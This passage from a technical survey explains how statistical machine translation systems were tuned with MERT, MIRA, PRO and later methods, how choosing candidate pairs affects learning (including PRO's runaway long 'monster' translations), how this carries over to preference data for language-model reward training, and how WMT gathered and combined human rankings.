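The comparison in the last column is inexact because the features were chosen differently. The workshop team searched for a good combination and stopped gaining after about a dozen features, whereas Shen and colleagues took the six baseline features and the 14 others that had done best individually. The three methods are indistinguishable anyway, since the 95% confidence range was ±0.9 BLEU. The features made more difference than the learner. Adding just one, the score from an early word-by-word translation model called IBM Model 1, raised the MERT system from 31.6 to 32.5 BLEU.

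Shen and colleagues also tried 56 features, many of which were nearly useless on their own. With these features, the splitting algorithm converged very slowly, and the version with uneven margins hadn't converged after 10,000 iterations. With enough poor features the lists may not be separable, in which case a perceptron never stops updating. These experiments gave little reason to think that pairwise training could work with thousands of features.

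### Tuning the decoder

Tuning changes the weights that the decoder uses while it searches, so unlike reranking, it can lead to translations that weren't on any earlier list. But the decoder has to add up the score as it builds a translation, so it can't easily use a feature that depends on the whole sentence.

The candidates also change during training, so tuning adds each round's candidates to a growing pool, as in Hopkins and May's loop. In their experiments, each round added at most 1,500 candidates per sentence, and MERT stopped after 30 rounds, or earlier if a round added no new candidates.

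The first few rounds of tuning can produce very poor translations. In *Hope and Fear for Discriminative Training of Statistical Translation Models*, Chiang (2012) reports a MERT run whose BLEU score was 10.6 after the first round and 31.6 after the second, and eventually reached 42.1. He also found that if the language model, which scores fluency, started with a negative weight, the decoder produced extremely long and garbled sentences, and the learner had trouble recovering.

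### MERT

*Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced MERT, the method most groups used inside this loop. In the 2010 proceedings of the field's main conference, Hopkins and May counted 15 papers that tuned statistical translation systems with MERT and only one that used MIRA, its main rival.

MERT doesn't use pairs. Let p be a choice of one candidate for every sentence, H(p) the sum of their scores under the weights w, and G(p) the gold score of the whole set, usually BLEU. The loss is

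max G(p) − G(argmax H(p)),

the best gold score available in the pool minus the gold score of the candidates that the weights pick. In Hopkins and May's toy example, with total gold score as G, the best choice is "he does not go" and "I do not go", with a total of 0.42 + 0.34 = 0.76. The weights [−2, 1] pick exactly these, so the loss is zero, even though "I go not" is still ranked above "we do not go". With [1, 0] the winners are "she not go" and "we do not go", and the loss is 0.76 − 0.30 = 0.46.

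This is the quantity we care about, and G can be ordinary BLEU rather than a sentence-level version. But the loss only changes when a different candidate wins, so it has no useful slope. Och solved this by searching along a line. If all the weights but one are fixed, each candidate's score is a straight-line function of that weight. The winner can only change where two of these lines cross, and a program can find all the crossings exactly.

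Suppose the weights in the toy example are [γ, 1]. "He does not go" then scores 3γ + 8 and "she not go" scores 6γ + 1, so the second overtakes the first at γ = 7/3. Doing this for all the candidates gives five intervals:

| γ | *il ne va pas* | *je ne vais pas* | Total gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −4 | he goes not | I do not go | 0.62 |
| −4 to 0 | he does not go | I do not go | 0.76 |
| 0 to 0.5 | he does not go | I go not | 0.57 |
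| 0.5 to 2.33 | he does not go | we do not go | 0.60 |
| above 2.33 | she not go | we do not go | 0.30 |

The search picks a value between −4 and 0. A method that tried small steps from γ = 1 would find scores of 0.57 on one side and 0.30 on the other, so it would stop at 0.60. The same procedure works along any direction in the space of weights. For real BLEU, the program recomputes the n-gram counts in each interval.

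MERT finds the best point on each line it searches, but it can stop at weights that none of those lines improve, even when much better weights exist elsewhere. Users therefore ran it from many starting points, 20 per round in Hopkins and May's tests. In *Regularization and Search for Minimum Error Rate Training*, Cer, Jurafsky and Manning (2008) gained as much as 0.98 BLEU on one test set by changing only the search strategy, so the usual strategies were missing good weights. Galley and Quirk's *Optimal Search for Minimum Error Rate Training* gave an algorithm that always finds the best weights for a set of N-best lists, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of sentences.

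The problem gets worse as features are added. In *Batch Tuning Strategies for Statistical Machine Translation* (2012), Cherry and Foster put the practical limit at about 30 features and gave two reasons. First, the search slows down and finds worse weights. Second, the usual protection against overfitting, a penalty on large weights, doesn't work. BLEU depends only on which candidates rank first, so multiplying all the weights by 0.01 leaves it unchanged, and the optimiser can avoid the penalty by shrinking every weight.

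### MIRA

The Margin Infused Relaxed Algorithm, or MIRA, was the established way to tune with thousands of features. It goes through the sentences one at a time and corrects the weights after each. In the version Chiang and his colleagues developed from 2008, it picks two candidates for each sentence. The hope candidate has the highest sum of model score and BLEU. The fear candidate, a bad translation that the model scores highly, has the highest model score minus BLEU. MIRA requires the hope candidate to outscore the fear candidate by at least the difference in their BLEU scores, which is a hinge loss whose margin varies from pair to pair. If the gap is too small, MIRA makes the smallest change to the weights that fixes it, up to a limit on the step size.

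For *il ne va pas*, suppose the weights are [0.05, 0], so the three candidates score 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30. If the toy example's gold scores stand in for BLEU, the hope candidate is "he does not go" (0.15 + 0.42 = 0.57) and the fear candidate is "she not go" (0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18). The hope candidate's model score should exceed the fear candidate's by at least 0.42 − 0.12 = 0.30, but the gap is −0.15, which is 0.45 too small. The difference vector is [−3, 7], and its squared length is 58. MIRA adds 0.45/58 times this vector to the weights, which makes them about [0.027, 0.054] and the gap exactly 0.30.

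Chiang uses the hope candidate as the good example, rather than the human reference, because training towards the reference can reward bad translation rules. He illustrates this with an Arabic sentence that literally says a piece of salted biscuit, a "pretzel", blocked someone's throat. The reference is "A pretzel, a salted biscuit, became lodged in his throat." A translation system might be able to produce this sentence exactly, but only with bad rules, such as one that translates the Arabic for "blocked piece of" as "a pretzel". The definition of the hope candidate includes the model score, which favours a translation that the system can reach by sensible steps.

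In Chiang's experiments on Arabic-English translation, improving on MERT required both more features and a good learning algorithm. With 13 features, MERT scored 45.2 BLEU on the test set and MIRA 44.9, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Chiang then added features for individual words and word pairs, typically 10,000 to 20,000 of them. With this larger set, plain stochastic gradient descent reached only 45.2, while MIRA reached 45.9, and then 47.3 after a change in how the processors shared their work. A related algorithm called AROW, which adjusts the step size separately for each feature, reached 47.6, which is 2.4 points above MERT with 13 features.

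MIRA took more work to set up. It needed special code inside the decoder to find the true hope and fear candidates, and it is hard to spread the sentences over many machines because each update depends on the previous one.

### PRO, step by step

Hopkins and May wanted a tuner that could handle as many features as MIRA but was as easy to run as MERT. Their tuner, PRO, keeps MERT's loop and replaces only the step that finds new weights. In each round, it does the following for every sentence in the tuning set.

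For each sentence, PRO draws 5,000 pairs of candidates at random from the pool. The candidate with the higher BLEU+1 score counts as the better one in each pair. PRO discards pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.05 and keeps the 50 remaining pairs with the largest differences. It then computes the difference vector for each pair in both directions, one as a positive example and one as a negative, which makes 100 training examples.

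Sampling is necessary because the lists are so long. A list of 1,500 candidates contains 1,124,250 pairs, so the 1,994 sentences in the Arabic tuning set would give about 2.2 billion pairs in the first round alone. With sampling, PRO needs at most 199,400 examples for those sentences. Hopkins and May prefer large differences because they want the model to rank good translations above bad ones and see little point in separating two that are almost equally good. They found the numbers 5,000, 50 and 0.05 by trial and error on one Urdu-English system, then used them everywhere.

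All the examples then go into a standard program for binary classification. Hopkins and May used MegaM, which does logistic regression, and reported similar results with a support vector machine and another classifier. The decoder can use the resulting weights directly.

Before decoding again, PRO mixes the new weights with the old ones:

w(t) = 0.1 × w′ + 0.9 × w(t − 1),

where w′ is the classifier's answer in round t. MERT starts its search from the previous weights, but the classifier has no such link to earlier rounds, and the weights could jump about without the mixing. The changes are slow. After ten rounds the starting weights still contribute about 35% of the total, and after 30 rounds about 4%.

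The toy example, in which no weights order all six pairs correctly, shows what the threshold can do. The conflict involves only three difference vectors: [−2, 0] for "I do not go" against "I go not", [4, −2] for "we do not go" against "I go not", and [1, 4] for "he does not go" against "he goes not". They satisfy

9 × [−2, 0] + 4 × [4, −2] + 2 × [1, 4] = [0, 0].

The same combination of the three score gaps is therefore zero whatever the weights are, so the gaps can't all be positive.

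The gold gaps for these pairs are 0.19, 0.03 and 0.14. The threshold removes the pair that [−2, 1] gets wrong, whose gap of 0.03 is so small that the comparison hardly matters. The other five pairs have gaps of at least 0.14, so PRO would keep them and produce ten training examples, all of which a linear classifier can get right. A real pool would still contain many conflicts between pairs with large gold gaps.

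### How well PRO worked

Hopkins and May first tested PRO on artificial data. They made up a gold weight vector and a pool of 500 "sentences" with 100 "translations" each. Every feature of a translation was a random number between 0 and 500. The gold weights determined how good each translation was, so a perfect learner would recover them. They measured the cosine similarity between the learned and gold weights, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. They ran the test three times for each number of features they tried, from 10 to 1,000.

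The similarity between MERT's weights and the gold weights fell rapidly as the number of features rose, whereas PRO recovered the gold weights almost perfectly at every size. When Hopkins and May added random noise with a standard deviation of 500 to the features, PRO also got worse in high dimensions, but it stayed far ahead. The measure favours PRO somewhat, because MERT is only designed to get the winner right for each sentence, and weights that differ from the gold ones may still do that. But MERT also failed on real data. With hundreds or thousands of features, its weights were so poor that BLEU stayed near zero in every round.

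The main experiments covered three language pairs and two kinds of translation system, one that assembles phrases and one that uses grammar rules. Each system had a small set of 15 or 19 features and a larger one. The test scores in BLEU were:

| System | MERT, small set | MIRA, small set | PRO, small set | Features in large set | MIRA, large set | PRO, large set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu, phrases | 17.7 | 17.9 | 18.2 | 2,250 | 17.8 | 18.1 |
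| Arabic, phrases | 41.2 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 6,333 | 41.7 | 41.9 |
| Chinese, phrases | 22.2 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 1,828 | 22.6 | 22.7 |
| Urdu, grammar | 21.4 | 22.3 | 22.2 | 277 | 22.8 | 22.8 |
| Arabic, grammar | 39.0 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 352 | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| Chinese, grammar | 22.7 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 517 | 23.3 | 23.5 |

PRO is never more than 0.1 BLEU below either of the others, and with the large feature sets it always at least matches MIRA. However, the MIRA tested here was a simplified version that picked its hope and fear candidates from a list of 30 instead of searching the decoder's whole space. Hopkins and May mention that in other tests on Chinese this shortcut had lost between 0.1 and 0.3 BLEU, which is about as much as PRO's usual lead. The results support their claim that PRO performs about as well as MIRA, but they don't show that it performs better.

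"Tuning as Ranking" asks readers not to compare the small and large feature sets, because it is about tuning, not feature design. But the ability to use more features was the main reason to give up MERT, so it matters whether they helped. With PRO, the effect of the larger set on the score ranged from −0.1 for the Urdu phrase system (2,250 features) to +1.3 for the Arabic grammar system (352 features), with no obvious relation to the number of features.

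PRO was also more stable than MERT. Both methods use random numbers, so repeated runs give different weights. Over five runs of the Urdu phrase system with the small feature set, the final test score had a standard deviation of 0.05 BLEU with PRO and 0.13 with MERT. Some of this stability may come from mixing 90% of the old weights with 10% of the new ones in each round, rather than from training on pairs.

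PRO's simplicity may have mattered more to its users than small differences in BLEU. Hopkins and May say that anyone with a working MERT system could add PRO in a couple of hours, and they thank an anonymous reviewer who implemented it during the review period and replicated their results. PRO also found the weights two to three times faster than MERT's line search did.

### Batch MIRA

The following year, Cherry and Foster compared eight tuners using the same decoder. They translated between French and English in both directions, using Canadian parliamentary records, and from Chinese to English. The feature sets had 7, 18 and up to 6,848 features. For each setting they tuned once on the whole tuning set and four times on random samples of 90% of it, then averaged the test scores.

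Two of the tuners were new versions of MIRA that run inside MERT's loop. The decoder first produces candidates for all the sentences in parallel. MIRA then updates using hope and fear candidates from the stored pool, without calling the decoder again. One version stores the candidates as N-best lists, and the other stores them as lattices. A lattice is a graph in which each path is a translation, so a small file can hold a huge number of candidates.

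These are the average test scores with the two larger feature sets:

| Tuner | Fr–En, 18 | En–Fr, 18 | Zh–En, 18 | Fr–En, large | En–Fr, large | Zh–En, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERT, lists | 40.29 | 40.02 | 31.58 | – | – | – |
| MERT, lattices | 40.39 | 40.13 | 32.39 | – | – | – |
| MIRA, online | 40.59 | 40.44 | 32.58 | 40.74 | 40.45 | 32.52 |
| Batch MIRA, lists | 40.64 | 40.35 | 32.50 | 40.75 | 40.52 | 32.61 |
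| Batch MIRA, lattices | 40.65 | 40.45 | 32.77 | 40.78 | 40.59 | 32.82 |
| PRO | 40.50 | 40.05 | 32.30 | 40.59 | 40.01 | 32.83 |
| Minimum risk | 40.57 | 40.30 | 32.52 | 40.60 | 40.47 | 32.79 |
| Structured SVM | 40.56 | 39.96 | 32.70 | 40.52 | 40.21 | 33.04 |

(Minimum risk training turns the scores into probabilities and maximises the expected BLEU. The structured SVM minimises a hinge loss like MIRA's over the whole tuning set at once.)

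Batch MIRA with lattices came first in five of the six columns, mostly by tiny margins, and was the most consistent of the eight methods. Batch MIRA with ordinary lists did as well overall as online MIRA, which was about ten times slower, mainly because it could use few processors. The list version was also nearly as easy to add to an existing system as PRO, so PRO lost much of its practical advantage.

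PRO came second for Chinese with the large feature set but last for English to French, where it did no better with thousands of features than MERT did with 18. Cherry and Foster point out a possible weakness in its loss. PRO sums the losses of all the pairs in its sample and rewards every correctly ordered pair, although many of those pairs have little to do with which translation ranks first. MIRA instead focuses on the worst violation for each sentence.

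The choice of pairs may be just as important. Cherry and Foster tried many settings of the original sampler and couldn't find any that worked for all their language pairs. They instead used an alternative from a footnote in Hopkins and May, which draws only 100 pairs and is more likely to accept those with larger differences in quality. The table therefore doesn't test PRO with its original settings, but the difficulty of finding settings that work is a weakness of the method. Others found that PRO could produce translations of the wrong length, again because of the pairs it learned from.

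Large feature sets also look less valuable in this comparison than in Chiang's experiments. For batch MIRA with lattices, going from 18 features to thousands raised BLEU by 0.13, 0.14 and 0.05. Cherry and Foster suggest that this is partly because their extra features only affected phrase scores, which were already good. Switching from MERT on lists to batch MIRA on lattices, with the same 18 features, raised BLEU more, by between 0.36 and 1.19.

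### Why neural translation ended this kind of tuning

In 2016, Neubig and Watanabe surveyed twelve years of this research in *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* and called tuning a fundamental part of virtually all modern statistical systems. Google began moving its translation service to neural networks the same year, and most of the field soon switched too.

A statistical system combined parts that developers had trained separately, such as a table of phrases, a language model and a model of word order. Each part gave its own score, and because training did not determine how much each score should count, developers set the weights by tuning. A neural translator is a single network that learns from pairs of sentences to predict each word of the translation. It scores a candidate by adding up the logarithms of its word probabilities, so there are no separate parts to balance.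 A few settings remain, such as how strongly to correct for length, but developers can find good values by trying several.

The old tuners could hardly have trained the network itself. MERT was already failing with a few hundred weights, and a neural translator has many millions, far more than a tuning set of one or two thousand sentences could determine. PRO also needs fixed difference vectors for its linear classifier, and a neural network has none. The pairwise loss itself doesn't require fixed vectors, as RankNet had already shown.

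## Choosing which pairs to learn from

A list of N candidates gives N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and most methods learn from only a few of them. PRO, for example, samples 5,000 pairs per sentence and keeps the 50 with the largest differences in BLEU+1. Sampling saves time, but it also affects what the scoring function learns, and a badly chosen sample can ruin the function.

### What large gaps gain and cost

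The quality gap of a pair is the difference between its candidates' gold scores. Labels are more reliable when the gap is wide. BLEU+1 can easily misorder two translations of similar quality, because a single synonym may lower a score by several points, but it rarely scores gibberish above a good translation. Choosing pairs with wide gaps also keeps the learner from fitting distinctions that hardly matter.

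Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, measured this benefit by removing the preference for wide gaps. When PRO accepted pairs at random from those above its minimum gap, test BLEU fell by 0.33 on an Arabic-English news task and changed by −0.05 and +0.03 on two versions of a smaller task, translating talks. The preference therefore seems to help a little, but not on every task.

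But the widest gaps nearly always involve the worst candidates. Suppose a fraction p of the pool is garbage with a BLEU+1 near zero. A random pair then contains exactly one garbage candidate with probability 2p(1 − p). If p is 0.5%, about 50 of PRO's 5,000 sampled pairs contain garbage and a real translation, which is enough to account for all 50 pairs that PRO keeps. A scoring function trained on those pairs learns to rank garbage below real translations, but it learns almost nothing about which of two reasonable translations is better.

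### How PRO failed on long sentences

Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel saw this happen in *A Tale about PRO and Monsters* (2013), when they tuned an Arabic-English system on the longer half of its usual tuning sentences and looked at the pairs that PRO accepted. In each pair, the "positive" is the better candidate and the "negative" is the worse.

| Round | Negative, words | Positive, words | Reference, words | Negative BLEU+1 | Positive BLEU+1 |
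|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 37.6 | 52.5 |
| 2 | 70.5 | 46.4 | 53.2 | 14.5 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 261.0 | 46.4 | 53.4 | 2.19 | 52.4 |
| 5 | 248.0 | 46.3 | 53.0 | 2.34 | 52.1 |
| 25 | 229.0 | 47.9 | 52.5 | 2.81 | 52.2 |

In round 1, the positives were slightly longer than the negatives, so the new weights favoured longer translations. The decoder then produced some that were far too long. These translations, which the researchers call "monsters", entered the pool with very low BLEU+1 scores. Because PRO accepts the pairs with the widest score gaps, most of its training pairs soon consisted of an ordinary translation and a monster. By round 3, the average negative was about five times as long as the reference.

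The next round of tuning is supposed to correct this kind of mistake. But PRO never removes anything from the pool, so the monsters kept filling the 50 places whatever the current weights produced. BLEU on the tuning set swung from round to round. In the run that the paper plots, it never rose above the score of the default starting weights.

The final system tuned with PRO scored 44.57 BLEU on the test set, while systems tuned on the same sentences with MERT and MIRA scored 47.53 and 47.80. PRO also did worse than MERT on a Spanish-English system, scoring 27.12 against 29.63. To test whether BLEU+1 was the cause, Nakov and colleagues swapped the metrics of PRO and MIRA. MIRA still scored 47.59 with BLEU+1, while PRO fell to 21.35 with MIRA's version of BLEU. The problem was therefore in PRO itself, and the researchers attributed it to PRO's rules for choosing pairs.

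They tried several other rules, running each three times. The table also gives results for tuning on the full set of sentences, where the monsters didn't dominate.

| Rule for choosing pairs | Test BLEU, long half | Standard deviation | Negative, words, last round | Test BLEU, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PRO | 44.70 | 0.27 | 229 | 47.80 |
| Lengths differ by at most 5 | 48.09 | 0.02 | 47 | 47.73 |
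| BLEU+1 differs by at most 10 points | 47.94 | 0.17 | 50 | 47.77 |
| No BLEU+1 outliers beyond 2 standard deviations | 48.05 | 0.12 | 47 | 47.47 |
| No BLEU+1 outliers beyond 3 standard deviations | 47.12 | 1.35 | 168 | 47.53 |
| Random pairs, no minimum gap | 47.87 | 0.15 | 49 | 47.59 |

Nakov and colleagues recommend limiting the difference in length, which gave the best and most stable results on long sentences and barely lowered BLEU on the full set. Random acceptance also removed the monsters, but it lowered BLEU by 0.21 on the full set, probably because it gave up the benefit of wide score gaps.

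The looser outlier filter let many monsters through, probably because monsters shift the average and widen the spread. If a pool consists of two tight clusters, one good and one terrible, a limit of three standard deviations removes the terrible candidates only if they make up less than a tenth of the pool. A limit of two standard deviations removes them if they make up less than a fifth. A fixed limit on length works regardless of how many monsters are in the pool.

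### Translations that are too short

Nakov and colleagues chose long sentences in 2013 because they were trying to fix the opposite problem, translations that were too short. On ordinary tuning sets, PRO's translations were 2% to 5% shorter than the references, while MERT's were within 0.5% of the reference length. The 2012 paper tests three possible causes on three combinations of tuning and test data.

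The choice of pairs had little effect on output length here. Removing the minimum gap, accepting pairs at random, or doing both changed the ratio of output length to reference length by at most 0.002, except in one case where it rose from 0.958 to 0.967.

The smoothing in BLEU+1 mattered more. Adding one to the number of matches and to the total helps short candidates most. A candidate that matches two of its four word pairs gets 3/5 instead of 1/2, while one that matches ten of twenty gets 11/21. The brevity penalty stays the same, so it becomes weak relative to the rest of the score. Nakov and colleagues partly corrected this by adding one word to the reference length too. The length ratios rose from between 0.952 and 0.981 to between 0.987 and 0.991, and test BLEU rose by 0.20, 0.04 and 0.65.

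Scoring each sentence separately also encourages short output. When BLEU is computed over a whole test set, a translation that is too long can make up for one that is too short. In a sentence-level score, words beyond the reference length can't reduce the penalty for short output any further, and they may lower the match rate. When the researchers gave PRO a BLEU score that included running totals from other translations, as MIRA does, the length ratio became 1.000 on all three tuning sets. MIRA began to produce short translations when they gave it BLEU+1. So the short translations came mainly from the gold metric and not, like the monsters, from the choice of pairs.

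The length of the tuning sentences also matters. Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015), in *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, compared tuning on short, medium and long sentences. MERT reproduced the tuning set's ratio of target words to source words almost exactly, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, and it did best when the tuning and test sentences had similar lengths. PRO, with a correction for short output, was less sensitive to the choice of tuning set, which changed its test score by up to 0.38 BLEU on average, compared with 0.65 for MERT.

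### Using every pair

Dreyer and Dong (2015), in *APRO*, avoid the choice by training on all the pairs. Their loss is the squared hinge, max(0, 1 − m)², where m is the score gap, so a pair contributes only if its gap is below 1. Consider a candidate with score h, and suppose that q candidates with lower gold scores have model scores h₁, …, h_q above h − 1. The loss from these q pairs is

Σ (1 − h + hⱼ)² = q(1 − h)² + 2(1 − h) Σ hⱼ + Σ hⱼ².

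The right-hand side needs only the number of these candidates, the sum of their scores and the sum of their squares. For example, if h = 2 and three worse candidates score 2, 3 and 4, the separate losses are 1, 4 and 9, which add up to 14. The formula gives the same total, 3 − 18 + 29 = 14, without comparing the candidates one by one.

A program can compute these totals for every candidate by going through the list in order of model score and keeping a search tree sorted by gold score. Each lookup takes about log k steps for a list of k candidates, so the total work grows as k log k instead of k². With 3,600 candidates, there are about 6.5 million pairs, but k log₂ k is about 43,000. On 2,748 sentences with an average of 3,600 candidates each, APRO took 8 minutes and PRO took 13, even though PRO used only a small sample of the pairs.

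Dreyer and Dong tested PRO and APRO on six language pairs. After ten rounds, APRO was ahead on five. Its largest lead was on Chinese to English, at 19.2 BLEU to 15.4. When tuning had finished, it led by 0.3 to 0.6 BLEU on four language pairs and by 0.1 on Arabic, and had no lead on Chinese. The test doesn't isolate the effect of choosing different output pairs, because APRO also uses a different loss and fully adopts each round's new weights, whereas PRO mixes them with the old ones. This difference in updating the weights explains much of APRO's early lead. But the results show that a tuner can work well without favouring pairs with wide gaps.

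APRO also has no sampler to adjust, and it gives the same result whenever it starts from the same weights. PRO's results depended on its settings. On English to Swedish, one of the 24 combinations of settings that Dreyer and Dong tried scored 7.9 BLEU, while APRO reached 23.0.

Using all the pairs still gives a mistake near the bottom of the list as much weight as one at the top. *Top-Rank Enhanced Listwise Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2017) instead starts from the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking, which treats the ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining candidate, and weights each choice by its position. In a list of 20, the first choice counts 20 times as much as the last. Averaged over three Chinese-English test sets, this beat PRO by 1.07 BLEU with one large feature set and by 0.73 with another. Without the position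 weights, the gains were only 0.18 and 0.07, so most of the improvement came from emphasising the top of the list.

SampleRank gets its pairs by making small changes to a current translation, such as swapping two phrases, rather than from an N-best list. In Haddow, Arun and Koehn (2011), *SampleRank Training for Phrase-Based Machine Translation*, the program draws one of the resulting variants at random according to the model's probabilities. It compares this with the variant that has the highest sum of model score and BLEU, and changes the weights only if the model and BLEU rank the two differently. On French to English, SampleRank reached 30.0 BLEU, against 29.2 for MERT, but this comparison favours SampleRank because Haddow and colleagues took the best score that each run reached on the held-out sentences. On German to English the two methods were about equal.

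### Several answers to one prompt

People can't rank 1,000 answers, so reward-model data usually have shorter lists. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Human labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI kept all 6 to 36 of the resulting pairs.

At first the developers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. The pairs from one prompt aren't independent. With nine answers, each answer occurs in eight pairs, so a single pass can use it for eight separate updates. The developers therefore put all the pairs from a prompt into a single batch element and averaged their losses. Accuracy on new comparisons improved a lot. Training also took less compute, because the model processed each answer once rather than once for every pair.

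The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the averaging also keeps a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as one with four just because it produces more pairs. PRO's limit of 50 pairs per sentence similarly keeps the longest lists from dominating.

### Old candidates and new ones

A language model's answers change as it trains, so pairs made from an earlier version may show mistakes it no longer makes and miss new ones. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models trained only on human demonstrations, and some came from models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Developers who use a reward model to label the pairs can replace them more often. In one experiment in *BEACON* (2025), the current model writes 16 new answers to every prompt in each round, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the pair. *Ada-RS*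 (2026) describes one version that samples from the current model and another that samples from a separate teacher model.

Older candidates can still be useful, because they keep the scoring function from losing what it learned in earlier rounds. In PRO, though, bad old candidates stayed in the pool and dominated the sample. Dreyer and Dong emptied the pool after ten rounds. Chen and colleagues kept the lists from different rounds but ranked each separately, which raised BLEU by about 0.4 compared with merging them.

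### Filtering by gap or by agreement

Developers of language models also discard pairs whose quality gaps are too small, which can remove most of the data. In an experiment in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum difference in rating from one to five reduced the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The share of preferred answers written by a stronger teacher model also rose, from about 30% at the lower settings to between 35% and 38% at the higher ones. It is therefore hard to tell whether a change in a model's performance after such filtering comes from the larger gaps, the smaller amount of data or the larger share of teacher answers.

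The reward model in *UltraFeedback* (2023), like Llama 2's reward models, uses the rated difference between two outputs as a margin in the loss, so pairs with small gaps can stay in the data. Ada-RS accepts each pair with a probability that depends on the gap in reward.

Another approach is to select pairs by how often the model already judges them correctly. *RightDiff* (2026) trains a reward model that writes out its judgements. The last stage of training uses 5,000 pairs that the model judged correctly in two to six out of eight attempts. This leaves out pairs that the model already orders reliably and pairs that it nearly always gets wrong, some of which probably have bad labels.

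*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports that choosing pairs that are difficult for the model worked better than choosing them by margin. This is compatible with PRO's use of pairs with wide quality gaps, which show how far to trust the label. Difficulty depends instead on the score gap, which shows whether the model has learned the comparison yet. Pairs with a wide quality gap and a small or negative score gap are especially useful, and MIRA's hope and fear candidates often form such a pair.

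### A controlled test of pair selection

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, varied the choice of pairs but kept the rest of the training the same. They sampled 200 answers to each prompt from a language model and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt they picked seven answers: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean score μ and to one and two standard deviations σ above and below it. These give 21 kinds of pair. The researchers trained four language models on each kind with DPO, a direct preference method, for 84 trained models in all.

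The evaluation used AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions, and scored each model by the percentage of questions on which an automatic judge preferred its answer to a reference answer, corrected for length. In most cases, the best pair to train on was the answer near μ + 2σ with the one near μ − 2σ. For Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this pair gave a score of 48.18%, about three points more than the usual pair of highest- and lowest-scoring answers, which has the widest gap. A pair with a small gap, μ + 2σ with μ + σ, gave only 34.63%.

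Pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers also produced the lowest training loss of the six kinds of pair that Xiao and colleagues tracked. They suspect overfitting, because the model learns these pairs easily but learns less from them about ordinary answers. The result resembles the failure of PRO, although Xiao and colleagues sampled the answers only once, so the bad answers could not get worse over repeated rounds.

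Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, give a theoretical reason to expect a trade-off when training reward models. Taking the best of more answers widens the gaps between the answers being compared, but leaves fewer comparisons among middling answers to connect the scores. They recommend sampling many answers when labels are scarce, and fewer when generating answers is the main expense.

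The usual rule of pairing the highest-scored answer with the lowest did worse as the number of answers grew. When Xiao and colleagues applied it to 400 answers, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 42.0%. The score rose to 49.1% when they still chose the preferred answer from all 400 but used the lowest of a random five as the rejected answer. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for an answer two standard deviations below the mean (μ − 2σ), but if the scores are normally distributed, it lies on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below. The exact position may therefore matter less than avoiding the extreme. The extra answers also added little, since an earlier team had reported 48.2% for the same model with the highest and lowest of just five.

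## Where the preference labels come from: metrics, people and models

PRO needs no human judges during tuning because it takes its labels from BLEU+1. These labels cost almost nothing and are always the same for a given pair, but they share BLEU's faults. Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015) found in *Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* that rule-based systems got much lower BLEU scores than statistical ones, even when people liked the rule-based output. For English to German, human judges ranked PROMT, a rule-based system, above 12 of the 16 entries.

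Open-ended questions to a language model often have no reference answer, so developers of reward models turned to people for labels. They usually ask people to compare outputs rather than rate them, on the grounds that comparing is easier and more reliable. Translation researchers have tested that claim for almost twenty years.

### Ten pairs from one ranking

WMT, an annual evaluation campaign that began in 2006 as a workshop on statistical machine translation, has people judge how well competing systems translate a shared test set. In its first two years, judges rated adequacy and fluency on five-point scales. *Ten Years of WMT Evaluation Campaigns* (Bojar, Federmann and colleagues, 2016) reports that the ratings were inconsistent, and that judges used the scales so differently that the organisers saw no clear way to combine the ratings. The organisers introduced ranking in 2007 and used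 it as their only method from 2011 to 2015.

In the ranking task, a judge sees the source sentence, a human reference and up to five anonymous outputs, and ranks the outputs from best to worst, with ties allowed. A ranking of five outputs gives ten pairs, and the judge reads the source only once. In an example from Lopez (2012), a judge ranked the system JHU first, BBN-COMBO second, RWTH and RWTH-COMBO joint third, and CMU last. JHU beats four systems, BBN-COMBO beats three, and the two tied systems each beat CMU, which makes nine preferences and one tie.

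In 2015, judges from 24 research groups completed 29,007 rankings, which took them almost 33 days in total. Before the judging, the organisers merged outputs that differed only in capitals, punctuation or spacing, so one ranking could cover more than five systems. This gave them 542,732 pairs instead of the expected 290,070, without extra work from the judges.

The organisers of WMT then had to turn the pairs into a ranking of systems. Counting wins is unfair to a system that happens to meet strong opponents. An early version of the count also gave credit for ties, which helped systems that resembled many others. In 2013 Hopkins and May, who had introduced PRO, proposed a Bayesian model of the judgements, which allowed rankings to be compared by how well they predict judgements. In 2014 the organisers tested three models this way on comparisons they had held back. The rankings were almost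 identical, but those from TrueSkill, one of the three, varied least between runs, so WMT adopted it.

TrueSkill was designed to estimate the skill of video game players. Two of its designers, Herbrich and Graepel, had shown in 1999 how to reduce ranking to classification. The method represents each system's ability as a normal distribution and shifts the means after every comparison, by more if the result was surprising. The organisers ran it on 1,000 random resamples of the data, dropped each system's 25 highest and 25 lowest ranks, and grouped systems whose remaining ranges overlapped. For German to English in 2015, one group contained systems with the ranges 2–3, 2–4, 3–5 and 4–5. The first and last ranges don't overlap each other, but both overlap the two in the middle.

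### How far the judges agreed

WMT measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)),

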